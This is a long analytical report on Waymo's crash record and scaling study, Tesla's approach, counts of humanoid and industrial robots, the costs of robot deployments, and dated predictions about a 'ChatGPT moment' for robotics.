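Waymo's case for expanding rests on its crash record. In the comparison that Waymo publishes online, its cars had far fewer crashes per mile than people did over 271.3 million driverless miles in five urban areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
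| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo counts every such crash that involved contact with one of its cars, whoever was at fault, using the reports it must file with the federal road-safety regulator. It calculates the human rates from police records and traffic volumes in the same counties. Dense districts have more crashes, so Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police.

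Some of the remaining differences could make Waymo look safer than it is. The human figures include drunk drivers and people in old cars, and the comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, although driving at night is riskier. Newer vehicles explain little of the gap, however. In a study of insurance claims covering 25 million miles, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models. The comparison also favours human drivers in one respect, because Waymo doesn't correct their rates of serious crashes and crashes that set off airbags for under-reporting.

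The comparison covers only surface streets in places with little snow. It also covers too few miles to show whether Waymo prevents deaths. At the national rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance.

The IIHS checked Waymo's record independently, using data from 2021 to 2024. It excluded scrapes and other incidents that an ordinary driver wouldn't report to the police. Over roughly 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The injury figure is almost identical to Waymo's own, which makes the result much more credible, though the IIHS had to rely on the mileage that Waymo chose to publish. The difference in all crashes varied by city. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin,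 where the sample was small.

Waymo's driving performance apparently carried over to new cities without years of extra practice in each. By Waymo's count, its injury-crash rate per million miles was 0.56 in Phoenix and 0.67 in San Francisco, its oldest markets, and 0.52 in Austin and 0.81 in Atlanta, two newer ones. But Waymo chose the newer cities and tested in them before opening, so the figures don't show how its cars would do on their first day in an arbitrary city.

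People still help Waymo's cars. In the third quarter of 2026, remote staff assisted them 161,824 times in California, about once every 206 miles, and the rate per mile was no lower than in the previous quarter. By comparison, an injury crash happens about once every 1.5 million miles. A robotaxi service can be much safer than human drivers and still need a person's advice several times a day per car, because the car can often slow down or stop while it waits for an answer.

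### Waymo's scaling experiment

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025) tested whether driving models improve predictably with scale. They used 447,000 hours of driving by the company's safety drivers, which is nearly as much data as Generalist's entire collection but covers only driving.

Their network receives five seconds of history, with the positions of nearby road users and the state of the traffic lights, and predicts how eight road users, including the Waymo car, will move over the next 11 seconds. The team trained 84 models with up to 118 million parameters. Prediction error fell as a power law in training computation, but the curve flattened towards a floor. Baniodeh and colleagues can't tell whether the floor reflects unpredictable human behaviour or the limits of their data and inputs.

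For every tenfold increase in computation, the best results came from making the network about 4.3 times larger and using 2.8 times as much data. But the best driving model was still about 50 times smaller than a language model trained with the same computation. The researchers suspect that driving needs more data for its model size because most recordings show dull situations, such as a car going straight. Ambi's parcel-sorting data also consists mostly of routine cases.

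#### Whether lower error meant better driving

The team fine-tuned every model to plan a path along a given route, using less than a thousandth of the computation spent on pretraining. The team then tested the models in closed-loop simulation, where each decision affects what the model faces next. A model failed a 30-second scenario if it caused a collision or made significantly more or less progress than the human driver had.

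The number of failures also fell roughly as a power law as pretraining computation grew. In Meta's RoboJEPA experiments, lower prediction error stopped leading to better performance when a robot had to reach around an obstacle. Baniodeh and colleagues found no such break, which they attribute to their controlled comparison of models that had the same architecture and differed only in scale.

Two of the three kinds of failure concern the car's progress rather than crashes, so fewer failures needn't mean equally fewer crashes. The researchers also caution that they tested too narrow a range of computation to establish a power law for driving performance. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) also found improvements in another simulator, but the gains for models trained to imitate drivers levelled off after about 20,000 recorded scenes. On this evidence, driving models get better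 with scale, but neither study found a point at which they suddenly became good enough to work without a person.

The 2025 study also doesn't explain Waymo's faster expansion. The company had opened in Phoenix before these experiments, and in May 2026 it introduced a taxi that is cheaper to deploy and better equipped for extreme weather. Without data on how each generation of software performed, nobody outside Waymo can separate the effect of larger models from the effects of better vehicles, more money and experience launching in new cities.

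#### Demonstrations from other people's cars

Self-driving cars can also learn from watching other road users, a source of easily collected data that robot arms lack. In a smaller experiment, Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the movements of the road users around a Waymo car, and the models could still predict how the Waymo car itself would move. Ten miles of watching other road users were as useful for training as two to three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers.

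Every trip through traffic provides examples from dozens of people who haven't agreed to supply training data, while someone recording box folding usually captures one pair of hands. The recordings all came from Waymo's own sensors, so video from ordinary dashboard cameras might be less useful for training.

### Tesla's bet on a general driving model

In the car industry, Tesla's bet most resembles the scaling-leap view. Waymo combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and prepares detailed maps. Tesla relies on cameras and uses recordings from its customers' cars to train a network end to end to turn images into steering and braking. If that network became reliable enough, Tesla could offer driverless rides across much of the country through a software update, without mapping each city first.

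Tesla's robotaxis have not spread as quickly as Musk predicted. In 2025 he said they would be available to half the country by the end of the year. Late that year, Tesla was still testing them in Austin with safety operators on board, according to *Waymo removes safety drivers in Miami ahead of 2026 launch*. Internet Info Agency reported that Tesla planned to open a public Cybercab service on 2 September 2026. Two months later, InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending* still put Waymo far ahead.

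Tesla says its technology is safer than human drivers, but the IIHS points out that Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage. Without Tesla's mileage, outsiders can't calculate how often its cars crash per driverless mile.

Waymo's lead isn't clear evidence against scaling, because Waymo and Tesla differ in sensors and maps as well as in how they train their models. Tesla's software can already drive on most American roads if a person supervises it. Robot foundation models are similarly broad but imperfect. They can attempt many new tasks and succeed most of the time. In driving, this kind of ability created a market for driver assistance years before it replaced any drivers. But the IIHS warns that paying attention to an automated system is monotonous and tiring, and that many drivers trust such systems too much.

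### How far the analogy reaches

How long validation takes depends heavily on the harm a failure can do. A car crash can kill someone, while a dropped box usually costs little. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 0.21 crashes with serious injuries per million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that its cars do better. Waymo had driven only 7.1 million by the end of 2023, so even a perfect record couldn't have shown this by then. In the second quarter of 2026, its cars drove 51 million miles in the five areas it reports on, a rate that covers 14 million miles in less than a month.

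Part of Waymo's acceleration may therefore have little to do with better models. A small fleet gathers safety evidence slowly, which gives the company and its regulators a reason to keep it small. Once the evidence is good enough for the fleet to grow, the larger fleet gathers evidence faster. A laundry robot's mistakes do little harm, so it could get through the slow phase in weeks. In this respect, other robots could spread faster than self-driving cars have.

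In other respects, driving is the easier problem. A car has to avoid touching anything except the road, its policy controls little more than steering and speed, and roads have standard markings and rules. A two-armed robot has many more joints to control, and the objects it handles can slip or bend. Driving took this long despite simple movements and plentiful data, so skilled work with the hands could take even longer.

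Driving also tests only part of the scaling-leap view. A taxi does the same job in Nashville as in Phoenix, so expanding to Nashville is more like moving a robot to an unfamiliar kitchen than teaching it a new task. Waymo's ten launches in 2026 are good evidence that a learned system can move to new places quickly once it is reliable. Freeways and snow are closer to new tasks, and they took years of extra work. Driving can't show whether learning one job makes a very different one easy, because Waymo's cars have only been used to drive.

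The long delay after the DARPA races is nevertheless weak evidence that scaling fails. Models have improved steadily with more data and computation, and the finished system has transferred well between cities. Driving is evidence against the assumption that a capable model quickly leads to mass use, at least where mistakes are dangerous. It also gives reason to doubt that the slow pace will last. Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, about five times its fleet of September 2026. If it succeeds, most of its fleet growth will have come in less than two of the eighteen years since Google began working on self-driving cars.

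## Robots at work in 2025 and 2026

Waymo's cars gave about half a million paid rides a week in 2026. Robots that have learned to handle objects do far less paid work, and it is hard to find out how much. Makers usually announce how many robots they have shipped, but some of those may be performing at trade fairs or in pilots with customers who are still deciding whether to use them. Paid work is better evidence of what the robots can do, although people may still be taking over remotely, as Weave's staff do when a robot makes a mistake folding laundry.

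### The official counts

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) collects the main worldwide statistics. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, from September 2026, factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and now have 5 million in operation. That total grew by 9%, the same as its average rate since 2005, so there is no sign yet of a jump caused by learning.

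Nearly all of the increase in installations came from China, which installed 354,000 robots, almost 60,000 more than in 2024. Elsewhere, gains in countries such as the United States and India roughly cancelled out declines in Japan and Germany. If better software had suddenly enabled robots to do many new jobs, installations would probably have risen in more countries. But the totals don't separate robots that learned their tasks from those that follow a fixed script, and several thousand robots of the first kind would be too few to notice in a stock of 5 million.

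IFR separately counts professional service robots, which do jobs such as carrying goods or cleaning for businesses. IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) puts shipments at almost 250,000 in 2025, up 24%, after growth of 9% the year before. The largest group, 117,000 robots, was for transport and logistics. Growth has accelerated, but carts that carry bins across a warehouse need very little dexterity, so companies can buy many thousands of them without robots becoming any more general.

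Amazon's newer robots include Proteus, Cardinal and the item-picking Sparrow, according to Sacra's *Revenue Concentration Risk with Anchor Customers*. But most of the fleet only moves goods around, so the total number of robots doesn't show how many products Sparrow picks or how often a person has to help it.

### Humanoids shipped and humanoids at work

The research firm Counterpoint estimates that manufacturers shipped 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, three times as many as a year earlier (*Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año*, 2026). The head of a Chinese industry body put shipments from China alone at more than 40,000 (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). Part of the gap may come from different definitions of a humanoid. For example, the Chinese manufacturer Unitree objects to its rival AgiBot counting robots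 on wheels as humanoids.

Counterpoint also estimated what the robots were for:

| Use | Share of humanoids |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and shows | 33.6% |
| Data collection and research | 27% |
| Guiding people in public places | 19% |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% |
| Logistics | 4.9% |

If these shares apply to the 22,000 robots, about 3,900 went to factories and logistics companies, including any that were only on trial. Similarly, Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but that the number actually working was only in the low thousands, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026).

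Helen Fang, an analyst at HSBC, attributes about half of the demand for Chinese humanoids to factories, far above the share Counterpoint estimates. Her estimate draws on visits to suppliers. A factory may buy a humanoid to test it or to record training data, so Fang and Counterpoint could be classifying some of the same robots differently.

The second-largest use in Counterpoint's breakdown is a reason to be cautious about sales figures. When a laboratory buys a hundred humanoids to record training data, shipments rise even though those robots have not yet earned money by working.

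Selling humanoids can already be a good business. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* puts AgiBot's revenue at nearly 2 billion yuan ($300 million) for the first half of 2026. Unitree made a net profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months of the year, more than three times as much as a year earlier. But we can't tell from these figures whether buyers use the robots for anything other than shows.

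A few Chinese companies have reported results from factory tasks. Nexithon Technologies reports that PIABOT's G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error in an eight-hour trial and cut the time per seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. If PIABOT fixed the length of the trial in advance, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.13% on the failure rate, which is excellent, though the trial covered only one job on one day.

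Another company, Aitu, sells sewing robots that succeed 97% of the time at separating pieces of fabric. That rate is much lower, yet Aitu's customers can expect to recover their costs in an estimated 18 months. Failing to pick up a piece of cloth presumably does little harm, so 97% may be enough.

### Robots with named customers

Agility's Digit has one of the best-documented jobs of any humanoid. At a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, it lifts plastic bins from wheeled robots and puts them on a conveyor. GXO, which runs the warehouse, confirms that Digit has moved more than 100,000 bins there since 2024. Nexithon Technologies calls this the only deployment in the public record that a customer has confirmed.

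Agility's slides from October 2026 list only three robots at GXO. Neither company has published how many hours the robots worked. At one tote a minute, a single robot could move 100,000 totes in about 70 days of nonstop work, so three robots could have reached that total since 2024 while standing idle most of the time. Agility also reports about 98% accuracy "while on-task". If that means totes placed correctly, about one in fifty is misplaced. The figure excludes any time the robots spend off-task, and the company has not published how often a person has to step in.

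Agility's customers sometimes report fewer robots than Agility does. The industrial supplier Schaeffler said in July 2026 that three of Agility's Digit robots were working in its American plants, while Agility's slides list eight. Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm had contracted for seven but was still deploying the first three in April. When Agility announced its plan to go public, it claimed "proven, active commercial deployments". The Robot Report quoted that claim but described Digit in the same article as in "commercial trials".

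Agility took in $174,362 in revenue in the first half of 2026. Infobae's *Agility debutó en la bolsa como la primera empresa de robots humanoides* (2026) gives the rental fee as $8,500 a month per robot, so that revenue equals six months of fees for about three and a half robots. Early customers may pay less, but the figure still suggests that they were renting only a handful of robots. Revenue was higher in 2025, at about $1.8 million, but more than half of that came from five robots bought by one of Agility's own investors, according to Krishna, in *Agility Robotics Becomes First US Humanoid Robotics Company to Go Public*.

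Robots from Figure, another American maker of humanoids, loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, according to IBTimes' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026*. That is about 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds. The pilot lasted 11 months, so the robots worked less than four hours a day on average. The public data don't include how often people helped.

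Skild makes much larger claims. Tutova reports that Skild's software runs hundreds of factory robots and that the company earned about $30 million in less than six months of 2025. Along with Skild's 60 or more customers, these numbers would be the strongest commercial evidence for a shared learned model, but they come from the company. If "hundreds" means fewer than a thousand, Skild's $100 million annual run rate is more than $100,000 per robot. Some of that revenue may pay for engineering on each customer's job, which would make Skild's business fit the application-by-application view better.

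In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began beta testing a service that lets developers upload their own data, fine-tune one of its latest models and run it on their robots over the internet. So the service still relies on data for the customer's task, even though the model is general. Generalist's results for GEN-1 come from its own tests, not from customers' sites.

The Norwegian company 1X offers NEO, a humanoid for household chores, which IBTimes lists for pre-order at $20,000 or $499 a month. Pre-orders show that people want the promised product, but not that it works. The price limits how much help from remote operators 1X could afford. At $25 an hour, $499 would pay for about 20 hours of an operator's time a month, with nothing left to cover the robot itself.

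| Robots | Task | Number | Autonomy | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's fleet | Mostly carrying shelves | Over 750,000 in 2023 | Shelf carriers follow floor markers | Amazon's own count |
| Digit at GXO | Moving totes | 3 | 98% accuracy "while on-task" | GXO confirms the work and the total |
| Figure at BMW | Loading car parts | — | — | BMW is expanding its trials |
| Robots running Skild's software | Factory work | "Hundreds" | — | Company figures |
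| Weave, with Physical Intelligence | Folding laundry | — | Staff step in remotely | Reported by the companies |
| 1X's NEO | Household chores | Pre-orders | — | Price only |

### Installing a robot in a warehouse

The GXO deployment began as a pilot in late 2023 and became a multi-year contract in June 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). A typical installation has six steps.

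A customer choosing a job for a robot looks for work that is tiring, repetitive and common enough to justify automating. Moving totes suits Digit because the totes are uniform and arrive at the same place. GXO has also run live evaluations of more than 50 logistics tasks with Apptronik, another maker of humanoids. A better model increases the number of tasks a robot can do, but someone still has to find one that would be profitable.

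Engineers build a test copy of the bins, shelves and conveyor away from the working line, so that failures don't hold up orders. GXO and Apptronik used Robot Park, Apptronik's test site. A better model needs less practice on the copy, but the copy takes just as long to build.

**Collecting task data.** This is where better models help most, since pretraining reduces the number of recordings that each new task needs.

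The robot has to be integrated with the machines already on site. At GXO, Agility's Arc software coordinates the handover from the wheeled robots to Digit and then to the conveyor. Arc also helps staff map the building and define the workflow. Making the robot better at handling bins doesn't speed up this integration work, although language models that write code might.

**Acceptance tests** check whether a robot meets targets agreed between the customer and the supplier. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, told TechCrunch that for the company's largest order, its Digit 5 robot must meet undisclosed targets for production, availability and accuracy in placing objects. A better model makes a robot more likely to pass the first time, but proving a given failure rate takes just as many trials.

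Someone has to maintain the robot, update its software and clear up after failures. Johnson told Fortune (2024) that warehouse employees who used to do physical work were becoming managers of the robots. A more reliable model needs fewer of these people, but worn joints and batteries still need replacing.

Suppose that a share *f* of the installation time goes on work that a better model speeds up, and that it makes this work *s* times faster. The whole installation then becomes faster by a factor of

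1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If f is 40%, a tenfold improvement makes the installation only 1.6 times faster, and even an instant solution would make it 1.7 times faster. If f is 90%, a tenfold improvement makes it 5.3 times faster. These shares are illustrative. f is probably high for jobs with difficult handling, where most of the effort goes into teaching the robot, and low for moving totes.

#### What it costs

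An on-site proof of concept for Digit costs $500,000, according to Infobae. The robot itself then costs:

| | Rent | Buy |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $25,000 | $220,000 |
| Software and maintenance | $8,500 a month, including use of the robot | $36,000 a year |
| Total over three years | $331,000 | $328,000 |

The proof of concept therefore costs more than a robot does over three years. It adds about $167,000 to the cost of each robot if spread over three robots, but only $10,000 if spread over fifty. This gives robot makers a strong reason to choose jobs that need many robots, such as moving totes, and to neglect those that need only one or two. Even if a model could do both kinds of job, most robots might remain in a few kinds of work until testing became much cheaper.

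O'Connor argues that planning, time and money will slow adoption, and GXO's experience supports her. Banker.bg's *Хуманоидните роботи Digit влизат на търговските пазари* (2024) reports that in July 2024 Johnson put Digit's full cost at $30 an hour and claimed that customers would recoup their investment in under two years. In 2026, more than two years after that claim, GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, said that the company had not yet made a return on its humanoids and expected one in a couple of years.

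Renting addresses part of O'Connor's objection, and IFR reports that more companies now rent robots to avoid a large upfront payment. But a rented robot still needs all six steps.

Some of the savings may have little to do with intelligence. Digit 4 works for two hours for every hour it charges, so it can work at most 16 hours a day. According to Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, Digit 5 charges in 9 minutes and runs for 90. It could therefore work almost 22 hours a day, or 36% more for the same monthly fee, without any improvement in its policy.

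### Whether one job speeds up the next

Supporters of early deployment expect each job to make later ones easier. McCormick and Beard argue that a company learns from successes which conditions its robot can handle, and from failures what to work on next. Skild expects data from each job to improve its general model, and Agility says Digit's value "compounds". Comparing how long a company's first, second and tenth applications took would test this directly. The companies have cited customers, revenue and robot hours as evidence, but these don't show whether later applications took less time.

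Some evidence from Agility suggests that deployments help later customers. The company says it designed Digit 5 around three years of feedback from production floors. The robot can repeatedly lift 22.7 kg, 40% more than its predecessor. It also charges faster and has a new safety system. These changes would benefit every future customer, but they are improvements to the machine and don't show that data from moving totes taught Digit another skill.

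GXO plans to use Digit 4 at two more sites, in Statesville, North Carolina, and Lebanon, Tennessee, from early 2027. It announced this in October 2026, only a few months ahead, but planning may have begun much earlier. The expansion also comes more than two years after the first contract. The farm-equipment maker AGCO's pilot in Kansas, in which Digit will sort and stack parts, will be a better test of transfer. Da Costa reports in *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street* that this pilot also starts in 2027.

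Skild gained more than 60 customers in ten months, or about six a month, but that rate doesn't show how long each installation takes. At a steady six a month, Skild would have 18 installations under way at once if each took three months, and six if each took one. It could have kept up the same rate with slower installations by hiring more engineers. Waymo likewise sped up its expansion mainly by preparing several cities at once.

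Even falling installation times wouldn't prove that the model was learning from one job to the next. Engineers get faster with practice and reuse their fixtures and software. Factories often describe this with a learning curve:

Tₙ = T₁ × n^(−b)

Here T₁ is the time for the first installation, Tₙ is the time for the nth, and b sets how fast the time falls. If every doubling of installations cuts the time by 20%, b is 0.32, the tenth installation takes just under half as long as the first, and the sixtieth takes about a quarter as long. Installers could plausibly speed up this much just by repeating similar jobs. To show that shared training was responsible, a company would have to publish the hours for each step and demonstrate that data collection shrank even when the new job was very unlike the earlier ones.

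### What record investment shows

Investors put a record $40.7 billion into robotics in 2025. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) gives the market value of industrial robot installations as a record $16.7 billion, less than half as much. The comparison shows how much investors expect from robots that don't yet do much paid work.

Agility went public at a valuation of $2.5 billion, about 1,400 times its 2025 revenue. Its investors may all doubt that humanoids will spread quickly and still think the shares are worth buying. Someone who gives a company a 5% chance of being worth $50 billion and a 95% chance of being worth nothing could reasonably value it at $2.5 billion.

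Sales can also reflect investors' hopes. Agility advertises more than $300 million in orders for Digit 5. All of that comes from one customer's order for 1,000 robots over three years, and the customer is a related party, meaning it has other ties to Agility. The order depends on milestones and gives the customer warrants (rights to buy shares) that take effect as the robots go into use. The customer could therefore profit from a rise in Agility's share price as well as from the robots' work. Agility had built only about ten Digit 5s, so the order is not evidence that the robot can do the job.

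Investment can still affect which prediction comes true, because it pays for the recordings, computing power and engineers that larger models need. But it does not guarantee the result. Investors also funded Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, and neither stayed in the business long enough to run a robotaxi service on Waymo's scale.

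## What companies and forecasters have predicted

Investors in robotics are relying on predictions, some of which are now old enough to check. Checking a prediction requires a date and an event that anyone would recognise, but the most widely quoted statements about robots often have neither.

### Jensen Huang and the "ChatGPT moment"

In January 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that the ChatGPT moment for general robotics was "just around the corner", as O'Connor recalls. A year later, a company press release quoted him as saying that the moment "is here" (NVIDIA, 2026). In his keynote speech the same day he said it was "nearly here", a difference that Fortune (2026) pointed out.

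O'Connor takes a "ChatGPT moment" to mean adoption as fast as ChatGPT's. By that measure, the moment hadn't come by the end of 2025. Global Times' *Humanoid robots’ ‘ChatGPT moment’ could come by 2027* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted just over 18,000 humanoid robots shipped that year, and that more than 85% of deployments were for shows, education, data collection and guided tours.

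Huang's own definition was much looser. Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the moment comes "when machines begin to understand, reason and act in the real world", with robotaxis among the first to benefit. But Waymo had opened to the public in 2020 and Google had announced RT-2 in 2023, so by this definition the moment had arguably arrived before he first predicted it. Nobody can fairly grade his statements, because they are wrong under the stricter definition and describe something that had already happened under his own.

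Nvidia has a commercial reason to predict a breakthrough in robotics. Fortune (2025) described Nvidia's 2025 announcement as part of the company's plan to create the next wave of demand after generative AI. Robot makers need chips and software while they are still developing their products, so Nvidia can profit from the expectation of a breakthrough years before one happens.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

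Brooks has been far more specific. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he has graded every January since. "NET 2028" means that something will happen no earlier than 2028, and "BY 2040" means that it will happen by then. In the summer of 2026 Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, reviewed the whole list. These are the entries that bear most on robots:

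| Event | Prediction from 2018 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A robot carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | Lab demo NET 2025, in use NET 2028 | Brooks knows of no plausible demo |
| A robot gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | NET 2028 | Brooks knows of no solid demo of even one |
| A robot can get around almost any American home | Lab demo NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030 | No lab demo, according to Brooks |
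| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 "(I hope!)" | Open |
| Driverless taxis run in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities | NET 2028 | Waymo serves 15 cities |
| A driverless taxi service in one major American city lets riders choose where to start and finish | NET 2032 | Waymo arguably does this already |

Brooks declared the three 2028 predictions correct about 18 months early. For parcels and elderly care, he argues there has been no real visible progress for over eight years. This would not convince someone who expects sudden leaps, because they would expect slow progress beforehand. Still, 18 months is very little time to develop, test and sell a machine that lifts people out of bed, so his predictions will probably hold.

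The prediction in the last row is harder for Brooks to defend. He doesn't accept Waymo as a counterexample, because in 2018 everyone was promising cars that would drive themselves, and Waymo's cars get help from remote staff and from gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open. They do get this help, but he agreed to count Waymo-style services towards the 50-city prediction, where the looser definition didn't change the result. By the ordinary meaning of his words, he was too pessimistic about driverless taxis by about a decade. He also expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026, and it had reached fifteen by November.

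Most of his robot predictions give a "no earlier than" date, so they come true if the event doesn't happen before then. Because robotics keeps missing its deadlines, anyone who names late enough dates will do well. His record is good evidence that company promises from around 2018 were too optimistic, but much weaker evidence about when the robots will arrive.

His newer forecast runs to 2036. In it, Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, expects that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands". He bases this partly on his argument about touch, and adds that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic. That leaves him a lot of room when he grades himself. He also predicts that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to be close to people "without new types of mechanical systems". This could face a test much sooner, since Agility plans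 to put Digit 5, which it designed to work near people, on general sale by the end of 2027. (Brooks isn't a neutral judge either. His company, Robust AI, sells mobile robots to warehouses and factories.)

### Wang Xingxing's changing dates

Wang, the head of Unitree, has given a date for the ChatGPT moment of robotics at least four times. Cho (2025), in *中 유니트리 “빠르면 3년내 로봇산업 ‘챗GPT 모먼트’*, reports his forecast of August 2025, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots may be years from*, the one he made a year later. China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026) and ITHome's *宇树科技王兴兴：目前物理 AI 已经看到被击穿的苗头* (2026) cover the two from October 2026. Turning his "years from now" into calendar dates makes them easier to compare:

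| When he spoke | If things go fast | If things go slowly |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | August 2026 to August 2028 | August 2028 to August 2030 |
| 20 August 2026 | August 2028 to August 2029 | August 2031 to August 2036 |
| 12 October 2026 | October 2027 to October 2028 | Not given |
| 22 October 2026 | October 2027 to October 2028 | October 2028 to October 2029 |

In October, he moved his earliest date for the moment about ten months earlier than his August forecast, but it was still more than a year later than the earliest date he had given in 2025. TechRadar presented the October forecast as a shift from a belief that the moment could take a decade, though a decade was only the slow end of his August range.

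The circumstances may have affected what Wang said. He gave the cautious August forecast the day after Unitree's shares rose 460% on their first day of trading. On 21 October Unitree warned investors that the humanoid business was still at an early stage, and the next day Wang told a conference that physical AI was showing signs of a breakthrough. Both statements can be true, since robots could become much more capable within three years even if few customers are buying them for real work today.

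#### The 80/80 test

Unlike Huang, Wang has given a specific threshold, which is that a robot should complete about 80% of assigned tasks in 80% of unfamiliar environments, from voice or text commands alone. This standard is better than most, and it measures what people who expect a scaling leap care about. However, it doesn't specify who chooses the tasks, how long the robot may take or whether it fails a task if it breaks something.

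The choice of tasks could decide the result. Laurente-Ticong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of 100 attempts in Artificial Analysis's simulated humanoid test, which looks fairly close to 80%. But every model steered perfectly around a warehouse and none loaded any laundry, so a tester could get almost any score by changing the mix of tasks. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once after the testers told them it was fragile.

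The test also needs to cover many places. Suppose testers try a robot in ten homes and pass it if it completes at least 80% of tasks in at least eight of them. A robot that can reach that level in only 60% of homes would still pass about one time in six. A robot that truly meets the standard might complete only 64% of tasks overall, if it did 80% of them in four homes out of five and none in the fifth.

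### Whether better general AI means better robots

Wang changed his mind after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and he thinks its successor, GPT-7, might solve the remaining problems in 2027. In 2025 he had argued that robotics already had enough data but lacked a good enough model. If he was right, robot makers could get that model from companies that build general models. Wang says these companies release major updates every month or two.

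Some evidence supports this. In Huxiu's *王兴兴低估了AI，梁文锋开始重估机器人* (2026), the commentator He An compares general models on the 42 simulated tasks of RoboDojo, with no fine-tuning for those tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.88% of the time and Astra 22.48%. Pairing Astra with Physical Intelligence's π0.5 raised the success rate from 26% to 48%. A general model could therefore speed up robotics by planning and correcting the work of specialised models, without replacing them. Unitree has also shown robots drawing and navigating with GPT-6 and no extra training, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *宇树王兴兴：具身智能最快明年迎ChatGPT时刻* (2026).

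General AI could also help by doing the engineers' work. Hu (2026), in *GPT-7可能将具身智能问题打穿”，机器人爆发会提前到来吗？*, describes Wang's plan for a cycle in which AI writes a robot's code, trains and deploys the model, and people only score the results. Engineers still do most of this by hand. If the plan works, adding a task would take less engineering work, even if chatbots never controlled robots directly. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, apparently reasons similarly. Huxiu cites a transcript that circulated among investors, in which he puts robots last in his company's plans because more advanced AI could then help design them.

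#### Objections

Astra raised the success rate on RoboDojo about 25-fold but eliminated only about a fifth of the failures. Reaching 80% would mean eliminating three-quarters of the rest, and two data points aren't enough to tell whether the next model will do that. Results also depend heavily on the choice of benchmark, since Astra did far better on RoboLab-120 with a different set-up.

The remaining failures may also be in the tasks that general models handle worst. Xu Huazhe, who runs a Chinese robotics start-up, found that Astra could pick up a chopstick, turn it and hand it over, but couldn't push things with it, stack boxes or fold clothes. Mu (2026), in *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子*, quotes him as calling complex physical contact the "last stronghold" of robotics companies. Wang described much the same problem in August, saying in Global Times' *Humanoid robots may reach 'ChatGPT moment' in about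 two to three years* (2026) that a robot seems almost to have hold of an object but can't correct the final small error. By October he also said that data from real robots is critical for the last few centimetres, which seems at odds with his claim the year before that data wasn't the problem.

A large model in a distant data centre is slow and stops working when the connection fails. In *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, the software developer O'Shei (2026) considers this unacceptable in industrial settings, though he thinks the cloud may suit high-level planning. He also cites Russ Tedrake of MIT, who notes that companies with robots on factory floors gather data there that general datasets can't reproduce.

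Wang Qian, who heads the robot company X Square, told the same Shanghai conference as Xu that general-AI firms would still have to collect physical data, build simulators and deal with hardware, and so would just become more robotics companies. He and Xu would both lose business if general models took over, so the concessions that some founders made at the conference are more telling. Zhu Zheng, whose company builds world models, thinks specialists have only one or two years to deliver what people expect of them.

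Wang Xingxing's prediction about GPT-7 involves a leap in robots' capability, but he expects the number of robots at work to grow in stages. Feng's *Unitree's Wang Xingxing sees tipping point for embodied robots' mass commercial adoption* reports that he expects commercial services to adopt them first, then industry, and homes last.

### Forecasts with numbers

Banks and research firms make forecasts that are easier to check. JPMorgan expects 60,000 humanoid shipments in 2026 and 1.75 million in 2030, according to Hindustan Times' *Robot week in China* (2026). Shipments would have to grow about 2.3-fold every year, passing 300,000 in 2028. Bảo Lâm's *CEO Unitree* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Wang predicted hundreds of thousands or even millions a year within two to three years. The lower end of that range is close to JPMorgan's forecast.

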